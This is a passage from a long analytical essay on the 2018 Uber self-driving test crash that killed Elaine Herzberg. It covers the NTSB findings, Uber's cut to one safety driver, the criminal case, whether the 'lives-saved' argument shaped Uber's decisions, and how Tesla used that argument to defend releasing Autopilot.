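Uber had also decided that, after the pause, the car would brake as hard as permitted only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound the alarm and slow gradually, although a pedestrian's chance of surviving depends heavily on the speed of the impact. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

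The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Those systems worked when a person drove the car and shut off when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber told investigators that this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module could not choose between commands from two systems at once.

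Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems working, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and the angle of her path. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Often it did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

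Volvo was testing its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In Volvo's simulation, the car's system began braking only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from how hard each system could brake.

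The NTSB accepted that Uber had switched off Volvo's systems because of real technical problems, but criticized the company for not replacing those systems. In some respects, the experimental software was worse at avoiding a collision than the ordinary safety equipment Uber had switched off.

### From two safety drivers to one

With those protections gone, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez watching the road. Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned handheld phones. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had ridden the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

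A television show was streaming on her account during the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

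The NTSB found that Uber's video of the crash, in which Herzberg seems to step out of darkness, made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, a Tempe police officer drove the same Volvo slowly towards a colleague who stood in dark clothes with a bicycle, and could see her from 637 feet away. Allowing for the curve that the car had just left, the board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

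The board described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A driver who has gone round the same loop 73 times has learned that nothing usually happens. Uber should therefore have expected its safety drivers' attention to slip and planned for it, though this does not excuse streaming a television show.

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, Uber put two people in every test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual the car did. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this co-pilot also called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base.

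In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs into one. It had mounted a tablet on the dashboard that let the safety driver record an event with one or two taps. Uber told investigators that the tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it increase the number of test cars. Vasquez began working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two people.

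If each safety driver works alone, the same staff can run twice as many cars. At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe base had 254 safety drivers working in shifts through most of the day and night to run 40 cars, so labour must have been a large part of the cost of every test mile even with one person in the car.

The NTSB thought that Uber had given up more than a note-taker. The second person could spot a hazard that the first had missed, and was also a reminder to the driver of what the job was. The driver, meanwhile, now had an extra task, which meant looking away from the road at the tablet from time to time. (The tablet played no part in the crash itself. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using it just before the impact, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.)

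A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, since their job involved looking at a screen. But an employee probably wouldn't stream television for most of an hour with a colleague in the next seat.

### Phone checks and the missing safety plan

Uber could have found out what its drivers were doing, because every test car had a camera facing the driver. The company told the NTSB that managers checked the footage at random. It could not document how often, and it said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers through these checks who had broken the phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its written rules made any physical use of a phone while operating a test car a firing offence.

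Eighteen violations in a handful of checks should have worried the company, because most drivers were never checked. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber encouraged safety drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once each driver worked alone, the person best placed to report them was no longer in the car. This also weakened the camera checks, which mostly depended on someone raising a concern.

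Other rules were just as loose in practice. Uber had a drug-testing policy modelled on the federal rules for commercial drivers but applied it differently from place to place, and the only employees tested before starting work had joined by May 2017. Vasquez was never tested, even after her supervisor came to the scene of the crash. Investigators found no evidence that drugs or fatigue affected her driving. Uber had no fatigue policy beyond a February 2018 memo telling supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being punished.

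The Advanced Technologies Group had no operational safety division, no formal safety plan, and nobody whose full-time job was managing the risks of road testing. It did have a technical team working on system safety, and Uber's ride-hailing business had its own safety team. The group's head of operations doubled as safety manager and had no background in safety management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported these gaps when the NTSB released its files.

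According to the NTSB, Uber's corporate "norms" guided safety in place of a plan. One read "We do the right thing. Period." Another encouraged employees to make bold bets and added that "failure makes us smarter." These norms are ordinary advice for app developers, but they don't specify how often supervisors should check the cameras or who has to approve the removal of a braking system.

### Probable cause

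The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

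Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The board could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her.

The order of that list, with the driver first, is not necessarily a ranking of blame, because the board's rules bar it from assigning fault and its "probable cause" often describes the last thing that went wrong. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

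Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, agreed with the findings and added his own statement. He objected to the word "accident" because he thought everything about the crash except its time and place had been predictable. He also saw automation complacency in Uber's managers. In his account, they stopped putting a second person in the car partly because "everything was going so well", and they installed cameras that nobody monitored.

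Uber told investigators about the tablet and the larger fleet, but the managers' confidence is Landsberg's own interpretation. That interpretation fits the test cars' crash record. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, an Uber test car had struck something only twice, once a bent post in a bicycle lane and once a parked car, after the safety driver swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. A manager who looked only at that record could have concluded that the second person was unnecessary. But Uber's cars had not driven nearly far enough to show how often they would kill someone, and the minor crashes could not reveal that the software did not account for jaywalkers.

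Landsberg also held Herzberg partly responsible, while acknowledging that some people would call this victim-blaming. He criticized NHTSA more harshly and wanted it to "put safety first and technology advancement second."

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there on March 26, and in May the company closed its Tempe operation. It carried out an internal review and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture. On December 20, 2018, it resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph, down from a maximum of 45 mph in Tempe.

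Uber went back to two people in each car. It renamed them "mission specialists", limited their time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two hours, and required them to pass a medical exam and drug tests. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and reported it to a supervisor.

The engineers kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on while Uber's software drove. They moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system would control the brakes when both issued commands. The technical obstacles that had led Uber to switch off Volvo's braking were real, but the company solved them during a nine-month halt.

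They also changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The engineers removed the one-second pause, allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. Uber then ran the data from the crash through its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash.

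Uber ran that simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months, so the result deserves some caution. The company also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. The NTSB noted that Uber had been planning some technical and operational changes before the crash, so not every improvement was a response to it.

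Uber also created a separate safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The company began to build a formal safety management system of the kind airlines use, which it expected to take four or five years. The NTSB said that these steps began to address the failings it had found. Uber could have taken most of them, including putting a second person in the car, before March 2018.

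### The criminal case

Prosecutors had to decide whether to charge the company, the driver or both. The case would normally have gone to the prosecutor in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, but that office had a prior working relationship with Uber. It therefore passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. In her letter of March 4, Polk (2019) called the relationship a conflict of interest and agreed to take the matter "for a charging decision only."

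Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation." The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she gave no further explanation, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber's conduct was not criminal or that prosecutors could not prove it was. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

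Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to KTNV. On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court can reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour.

Her lawyers disputed the best-known claim about the case, that she was watching a television show. They said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging program used by Uber employees. The streaming records can't settle this, because they show that the show was playing but not which screen she was watching. But she had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat.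 Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two accounts.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Albert Jaynes Morrison, one of her lawyers, asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said, according to NHPR. Tiffany Brady, the prosecutor, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," to keep her eyes on the road. Both descriptions fit the NTSB's findings. Vasquez failed at a simple task, and Uber had set up its testing so that one person's failure could kill someone.

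### The lives-saved argument in the investigation

The NTSB never cites the lives-saved argument as a cause of the crash or as a reason for anything Uber did. It comes closest when it mentions the promise that automated driving systems will be safer than human drivers. Until companies fulfil that promise, the board wrote, testing on public roads "requires appropriate safeguards."

The NTSB accepted much of what Uber's executives said about human drivers, but still thought that Uber had tested its cars badly. It began its Senate testimony after the investigation with the 36,560 people who died on American roads in 2018. It linked the large majority of those crashes to human error and said that automated vehicles could reduce the toll significantly. Landsberg, in his statement on Tempe, likewise attributed more than 90 percent of crashes to driver error.

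The board's silence about Uber's motives is weak evidence of what they were. Its investigators wanted to know which protections had failed and how to prevent another crash, which they could learn without finding out why managers were in a hurry. Employees' accounts and the company's internal pressures are better evidence of motive.

The reasons Uber gave for individual decisions are stronger evidence. It told investigators that it suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, disabled Volvo's system because its radars and brake commands conflicted with Uber's, and moved to one safety driver because the tablet made the job simpler and using one driver per car let it run more cars. Uber chose what to tell the board, so the list may be incomplete. But only the wish to run more cars has an obvious connection to the lives-saved argument, and a company that just wanted to beat its competitors would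 have had the same wish.

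## Did the lives-saved argument drive Uber's choices?

Uber's leaders often made the lives-saved argument in public, but it is harder to establish whether it affected their decisions. The evidence comes from interviews, messages that became public when Waymo sued Uber, and employees who talked to journalists after the Tempe crash. The employees mostly described other pressures, above all the need to impress a new chief executive and catch up with rivals who were well ahead.

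### What Uber told the public

Uber announced its first test car in Pittsburgh in May 2016. In *Steel City's New Wheels* (2016), a post on its blog, the company called real-world testing "critical" and cited 1.3 million road deaths a year, along with the 94 percent figure for human error. It added that "every day of testing leads to improvements." These statements make up nearly the whole lives-saved argument, including the premise that cars get better by driving on public roads. Uber also wrote that it was focused on making the technology safe for pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

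Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, made the same case a month later at a World Economic Forum meeting in China. He said Google had worked on the cars for eight years because "a million people die every year in cars, from human error" (quoted in Hutt, *Uber is rolling out its first self-driving cars*).

Kalanick gave a fuller version that August. In *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, Carson reminded him that he had called the technology existential for the company and asked where the threat came from. Kalanick replied that the world was going to go self-driving because "a million fewer people are going to die a year", traffic and pollution would fall, and people would get back trillions of hours. He said that with Google and others working on it, "this thing is going to happen", and that if a rival got there first and ran a cheaper or better ride service, "then Uber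 is no longer a thing."

In that answer, Kalanick gives the lives saved as a reason to think self-driving cars are inevitable, not as a reason for Uber to hurry. By his account, Google was ahead and would carry on, so most of the lives would be saved with or without Uber. An advocate could reply that a second strong competitor makes the first move faster and lowers fares, which would spread the cars sooner, but Kalanick didn't argue that. He said he had to be "tied for first at the least."

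Later in the interview, Carson asked about Uber's human drivers, who stood to lose their work. Kalanick predicted that there would be more of them, not fewer, and then used the lives-saved argument to answer the question about jobs, saying that "we are talking about a million lives a year being saved."

Raffi Krikorian, the engineering director, also brought up road deaths when Popular Science asked him about competitors. He said in the same interview that after a first crash Uber would make sure everyone was safe, study what went wrong and see "if there's more data to feed the system." He did not sound rushed, though, and expected the cars to need a long time before they could handle everything they met on the road.

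John Bares, who ran the Pittsburgh centre, described safer roads as "the thing that tugs me," according to TribLive. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but none of these 2016 statements is about a safety decision. An engineer can sincerely want to save lives without having a view on how many people should sit in a test car.

### Levandowski's messages

Anthony Levandowski is the person most likely to have acted on the argument. He was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars until early 2016, when he left to found Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto within months and put him in charge of its self-driving unit. Waymo, Google's renamed project, sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, and they settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial.

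He had a personal reason to care about road deaths. His girlfriend was nine months pregnant when she was caught in a pile-up on the Golden Gate Bridge. She and the baby were unharmed, and he maintained that self-driving cars would have prevented the crash. *The long road to Google's self-driving car* (2013) described him as wanting the cars on the road as soon as possible.

In January 2016, while still at Google, Anthony Levandowski wrote to Larry Page, the company's co-founder, that "We don't need redundant brakes & steering." He argued that the team needed better software and would get it faster by deploying the first 1,000 cars as soon as possible. He complained that some colleagues seemed "afraid to ship." Jeong published these messages in *Uber's former head of self-driving cars put safety second* two days after the Tempe crash.

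Levandowski's message comes closer than any other in the public record to showing the lives-saved argument shaping a safety decision. An influential engineer, he argued privately against safety redundancy on the grounds that cars learn by driving. But he was writing about Google's cars, and Google did not take his advice. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, testified that he and Levandowski "had different points of view on safety." In the lines that became public, Levandowski also wrote about the speed of software development, not the people whom faster development would save.

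Levandowski's texts to Kalanick were about winning. He wanted "to take all the shortcuts we can find," and he wrote, "I just see this as a race and we need to win." When Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new cars would carry all the hardware for full self-driving, Levandowski thought this might make the technology less frightening to the public. Kalanick replied, "Got to get software runnin." Verdict quoted the line "Reality that matters is catching up" from trial documents about Kalanick. Waymo's lawyers told the jury that Kalanick had urged employees to find "cheat codes" to speed up development, according to The Drive's *Uber And Waymo Lawyers Hurl Accusations In Opening Statements*.

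The trial evidence is weaker because Waymo's lawyers wanted to show that Uber would cheat to win, which gave them reason to pick messages about racing rather than road deaths. Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017) covered a wider set of messages, scores of pages that Uber had given the court, and identified the men's big worries as completing the Otto deal in secret and staying ahead of competitors.

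Levandowski's most quoted remark comes from a 2018 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, which KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* excerpted. He said that for anyone whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern," because it is always safer to leave the car in the driveway. That is true, but every company that tests on a public road has accepted some risk, and the remark doesn't indicate how much he would accept.

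Duhigg describes a 2011 incident at Google. Levandowski had changed the software in the company's cars so he could take them on routes the project had ruled out. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, objected, and the two men went for a ride to settle the matter. Their Prius boxed in a Camry that was joining the freeway. The Camry spun into the median, Levandowski swerved to miss it, and Taylor injured his spine so badly that he needed several operations. Neither man went back to check on the other driver. According to Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry*, which reprinted the passage, nobody told the police that the software had played a part. Levandowski later defended the incident as a valuable source of data and emailed colleagues a video of it.

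New York magazine also reported that after a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, Levandowski told a group of Uber engineers, "I'm pissed we didn't have the first death." He denies saying it. After he left Uber, he described his safety record as "second to none in this industry" in a post that Electrek quoted.

### A ride for the new chief executive

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in the summer of 2017. By then Eric Meyhofer, a hardware engineer, was running the self-driving unit. In late 2018 Business Insider interviewed seven people who had worked there around the time of the crash, and read internal emails and meeting notes. These employees said the unit's leaders were afraid Khosrowshahi would close it. The unit was spending at least $600 million a year and was far behind Waymo, and news reports had suggested that he should shut it down.

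The leaders planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride in about April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Meyhofer liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle." Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that Khosrowshahi had cancelled an April visit to Phoenix to check on the program. This report fits the employees' account. Uber said the cancellation had nothing to do with the crash.

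In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document saying that each ride in the year-end demonstration could include only one "bad experience," such as a hard brake or a jerk that might startle a passenger. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. One employee told Business Insider that this might also make the ride smoother.

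The engineers gave a different reason in the email. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres had "real-world risk" if the safety driver didn't take over in time and other motorists weren't paying attention, so it was better to suppress the manoeuvres and rely on the safety driver. That roughly matches what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. The two-day gap is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the product document caused the change. A few weeks later the engineers restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking. Restoring the swerving suggests that they were adjusting the system and hadn't simply obeyed an order to make it smooth.

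Whichever motive was stronger, the engineers were comparing a false alarm with a missed obstacle over the next few seconds of driving, not a slower program with deaths in 2040.

Brad Templeton, who had argued for taking risks in testing to save more lives later, thought Uber had made a mistake here. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* he accepted a comfortable ride as a long-term aim, but only once a company has made sure that it won't significantly compromise safety.

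Uber also faced financial pressure. It was losing a great deal of money, and self-driving cars could remove the cost of paying drivers. Morris, citing the New York Times, reported that the company planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Senior engineers in the unit earned more than $400,000 a year and directors about $1 million, pay they would lose if Khosrowshahi closed the unit. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. "I swear that everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure," a former engineer told Business Insider. Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had recently ended them.

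Former employees who talk to reporters often have grievances, and these accounts don't all agree. An engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer blamed poor communication, saying one team didn't know that another had disabled a feature. Nat Beuse, whom Uber later hired to run safety for the unit, denied that it had been reckless. "The perception is we were doing something way crazy," he said, according to WardsAuto's *Uber Improves 'Safety Culture' in Aftermath of Fatal AV Accident*, and he referred readers to the company's internal review. But the documents Business Insider saw support the employees on the main points, including the demonstration and the limit on bad experiences.

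### Warnings before the crash

On March 13, 2018, five days before Elaine Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the unit's head and other executives and lawyers. The technology news site The Information obtained the email, and *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) summarised it.

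Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the safety driver or the software. He reported damage to a car on about half the days in February. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote (also quoted in Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). He thought that Uber had not properly vetted or trained several of its safety drivers and that it rarely fired those who kept driving badly. He asked for "a culture rooted in safety" and, according to Gizmodo, a return to two people per car.

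Miller's count is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. Damage every other day would mean about 14 damaged cars in February alone, while the NTSB listed 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. Miller probably included scrapes such as curb strikes, or damage that happened while a person was driving. If so, his email is better evidence of careless driving and weak discipline than of dangerous software.

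The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reported that Miller left Uber three days after sending the email. Uber said that its internal safety review after the crash covered the information in the email. No executive's reply has become public, so it is unknown whether anyone answered Miller, or whether an answer cited a deadline, a budget, or future lives saved. Gizmodo wrote that the executives ignored him. They had five days between the email and the crash, which was enough time to take cars off the road, but not doing so in that time doesn't prove that they had decided against it.

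A few days before the crash, Meyhofer received another warning, an email from one of the lead safety drivers with a long list of complaints about how the unit treated its drivers. The complaints included long hours and too little guidance from managers about what to watch for. The drivers' biggest grievance was the switch to one person per car. A software engineer compared labelling events on the tablet while driving alone to looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. Business Insider's sources said that Meyhofer had been frustrated with people he saw as naysayers, but he had little time to act on this email before the crash.

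Some employees objected to the change when Uber made it, according to the New York Times report that Morris cited. After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab that the second person had only ever taken notes and that the company could get the same information from the car's logs after the car returned to base. Uber gave the NTSB a different explanation, that a tablet let the driver record events during the trip. Both explanations may be partly true, but if the logs had been enough, the driver would not have needed to use a tablet on the road.

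Two former safety drivers described the work to CityLab. Shifts lasted eight to ten hours with one scheduled 30-minute lunch break, and drivers often repeated the same loop with nobody to talk to. One, who had worked the route in Tempe where Herzberg died, said he could go an hour or two without needing to take control. The other, Ryan Kelley, who had driven in Pittsburgh, said a colleague in the passenger seat had kept him alert and watched the pavements for people about to step out.

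Uber had fired both men for safety violations, one for using his phone while the car was moving and Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes. The firings are a reason to treat their complaints about the company with care, but hardly weaken their accounts of boredom, which fit what research on automation complacency would predict.

### How miles became the measure of progress

Kelley also said that some managers pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks, although Uber never set drivers a mileage goal. He told Business Insider (*Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*) that in December 2017 the pressure to log miles was so intense that drivers felt they shouldn't stop to use the bathroom. Stopping could disrupt the car's software, and rebooting could take up to an hour. Uber said that drivers could take short paid breaks when needed. Its written policy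 required a break after four and a half hours of driving, and the NTSB found that it awarded safety drivers' bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not for distance.

So the pressure probably came from higher up in the company. According to half a dozen employees and documents that Business Insider reviewed, Meyhofer wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures, such as miles driven. Fortune (2017) reported that leaked documents from March 2017 showed Uber had raised its weekly mileage from 5,000 to 20,000 while safety drivers were still taking over about every 0.8 miles. That is about 25,000 takeovers a week at the higher mileage. The fleet passed one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December. In November, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars and concentrated on driving.

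The lives-saved argument and the pressures inside Uber could have led to the same decisions. If cars get safer by driving, a company that drives more both improves its product and brings forward the day when the product saves lives. A manager who wants to show the boss more miles and one who wants fewer road deaths would then both have reason to cut the crew from two to one.

Miles are a poor measure of safety. Companies mostly watched two figures, the total distance and the average distance between disengagements. Suppose safety drivers take over 5,000 times in 10,000 miles, or once every 2 miles. If engineers fix the faults behind 1,000 of those takeovers, the average rises to 2.5 miles. It also rises to 2.5 if the safety drivers let 1,000 doubtful moments play out to see what the car does. A manager who sees only the average can't tell whether the software has improved or the testing has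 become more dangerous.

Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its ways of measuring progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives." In a later study, Miller made a similar criticism of the whole industry, calling miles per disengagement "not meaningful in terms of safety" and accusing companies of inflating it. In *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, Templeton noted that Uber had conceded this point and admitted that going down to one safety driver was a mistake.

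Some people at Uber doubted its metrics before the crash. In 2017 its self-driving unit approached RAND and offered to support research on how to measure the safety of self-driving cars, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018). The offer suggests that the company cared about more than its mileage total.

Total distance is also a flawed measure, because how useful a mile is depends on what the engineers do with it. Uber's 50,000 laps of the Tempe loop come to roughly 560,000 miles on the same few streets, yet the software still didn't account for jaywalkers. According to a former engineer, the drivers complained that they "were being asked to drive around in circles" and that their feedback changed nothing.

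Software team leaders were hearing about hundreds of problems every week, and engineers told Business Insider that the unit had almost no useful simulation software for working through them. Uber was probably held back mainly by the work of fixing faults it already knew about, and more miles would mostly have added to the list. If so, the extra driving Uber got from one-person crews did little to bring a safe car closer, and the lives-saved argument, even if sound, gave no reason for it.

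### Cause, licence or justification

Rafaela Vasquez was already working alone when RAND published its half-million-lives estimate in November 2017, so that report can't have led Uber to remove the second operator, though companies later found it useful. The lives-saved argument itself could still have influenced the decision, because Uber had been making it since at least May 2016.

More importantly, the people who had made the argument most loudly, or had written most carelessly about risk, had left their posts before the unit cut its crews and limited the car's braking. Uber removed Levandowski as head of the unit in April 2017 and fired him in May, and Kalanick stopped being chief executive that summer. Levandowski had led the unit for months, and habits he started may have continued after he left. But in Business Insider's two investigations, employees recall the demonstration, the mileage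 and the competition, and none recalls Meyhofer or his deputies defending a decision by pointing to road deaths.

The present evidence does not support the claim that the lives-saved argument directly caused Uber's choices. Every decision that contributed to Herzberg's death has a different recorded reason, and the employees who distrusted those reasons suspected that the real motive was ambition or money.

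A weaker claim is that nobody at Uber cited future lives in a meeting, but the belief that the cars would save them made risks easier to accept and critics easier to dismiss. Niedermeyer made the best case for this in *After Levandowski's Indictment, Will Silicon Valley See the Error of Its Ways?* (2019). He saw Levandowski's remark about safety as part of a wider belief in the technology industry that the ends justify the means, and he held that Uber's rush for miles contributed to the death. The evidence for the rush is good, but his evidence for the belief was public remarks by Levandowski, Elon Musk and others, none of whom ran Uber's tests in the months before the crash. He also blamed a race funded by venture capital, which explains most of the same facts without the belief.

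Waymo is another difficulty for this view. Its leaders made the same promises about road deaths, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company held itself to a high standard because it "was founded to improve road safety." Believing that self-driving cars will save lives can therefore be a reason for care. If that belief encouraged risk-taking at Uber, something else about the company must explain why, most likely its fear of closure and how far it was behind Waymo.

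The lives-saved argument most plausibly licensed Uber's pursuit of mileage. Uber publicly tied daily testing to saved lives, and its self-driving unit then treated distance as progress without asking often enough what it was learning from each mile. But the whole industry shared that belief, and a company that wanted only to sell cheap rides would have held it too, so Uber would still have chased miles without the argument about road deaths. It is also hard to see why Uber had to remove the second operator from its test cars by the end of 2017 without Waymo's lead, Uber's losses and the threat of closure.

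The record shows that Uber used the argument as a public justification. Kalanick and Krikorian both brought up road deaths when interviewers asked about competition, and Kalanick did so again when the subject was jobs. They may well have believed what they said. The record doesn't show that the argument drove Uber's choices, but an internal reply to Miller, or to the employees who objected to one-person crews, could still change that conclusion if one exists and mentions the deaths that delay would cause.

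## How did Tesla use the argument to release driver assistance to customers?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited safety as the main reason for releasing Autopilot to customers long before a Tesla could drive itself. Uber's leaders, by contrast, tended to bring up road deaths when interviewers asked about competitors or jobs. Autopilot is only driver assistance, so Tesla's customers had to supervise it. This was much the same job that Uber paid its safety drivers to do, but Tesla's customers did it untrained and at their own expense.

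### Musk's moral case

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. On May 7, 2016, a Model S with Autopilot on drove into the side of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Model S driver. NHTSA opened an investigation on June 28. Two days later Tesla responded with a post that WRAL TechWire reprinted. The company said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, and compared it with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States.

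Three weeks later, Musk (2016) explained in *Master Plan, Part Deux* why Tesla had not waited. He wrote that the most important reason was that Autopilot "when used correctly" was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. Delaying it for fear of hostile coverage or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible." He mentioned only selfish reasons for delay, but a company might also wait because it doesn't know how its customers will behave once the car is steering.

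The plan also contains a commercial reason for early release. Musk expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of evidence before they approved true self-driving. Tesla was collecting just over 3 million miles a day from its customers' cars, so it would need about five and a half years. Uber's test fleet, with paid staff in every car, reached a total of two million miles in December 2017. Musk also promised that owners would one day earn money by sending their cars out as taxis.

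Musk may well have believed that Autopilot was saving lives. But he published the moral case for releasing it nine months after the release and less than eleven weeks after the Williston crash, so it is better evidence of how Tesla defended the decision than of why Tesla made it.

In October 2016, at a question-and-answer session about Tesla's new self-driving hardware, Elon Musk used the argument against journalists. He complained that reporters covered Autopilot crashes and neglected the 1.2 million people who died each year in cars driven by humans. He told them that if, by writing a negative article, "you effectively dissuade people from using an autonomous vehicle, you're killing people." The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill* quoted the reply from two Jalopnik writers, who called his outlook "an abdication of responsibility."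 The newspaper also acknowledged that some headlines had blamed Autopilot for crashes that were other drivers' fault.

Tesla did not sell an autonomous vehicle in 2016, so Musk was defending a driver assistance feature by pointing to the lives a future product might save. By his reasoning, if a frightening article can kill people by putting them off a safer car, so can an exaggerated safety claim that persuades drivers to look at their phones.

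### One death in 130 million miles

Tesla's comparison with the national death rate was too weak to support any conclusion. If Autopilot had been as dangerous as average American driving, about 1.4 deaths would have been expected in 130 million miles, with a 60 percent chance of one death or none. Even if Autopilot had been twice as dangerous, the chance of one death or none would have been about 24 percent. The blog post *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) accepted all of Tesla's figures and still concluded that the company had "a really long way to go" to demonstrate that Autopilot was at least as good as a normal vehicle.

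More miles would not have fixed the comparison, because the two sets of miles involved different mixes of vehicles and roads. The national figure covers every road and every vehicle, including motorcycles and twenty-year-old cars without modern airbags. Teslas were new, expensive and full of safety equipment, and Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which are the safest roads per mile. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, cites Pennsylvania figures showing a death rate on state highways without controlled access 6.5 times the rate on the state's turnpike. Suppose that limited-access roads have half as many deaths per mile as all roads combined. A system that made no difference at all would then look twice as safe as the average driver if people used it only on limited-access roads.

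Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016), published the day after the plan came out, noted that it was unclear how Musk had reached his conclusion. Tesla did not immediately respond to Nextgov's questions.

### "When used correctly"

Musk's claim was about Autopilot used perfectly, but the number of lives it saves depends on how people typically use it. Automation complacency widens the gap between the two, because drivers who come to trust the system pay less attention. Doctors make the same distinction for the contraceptive pill, quoting one failure rate for perfect use and another for typical use.

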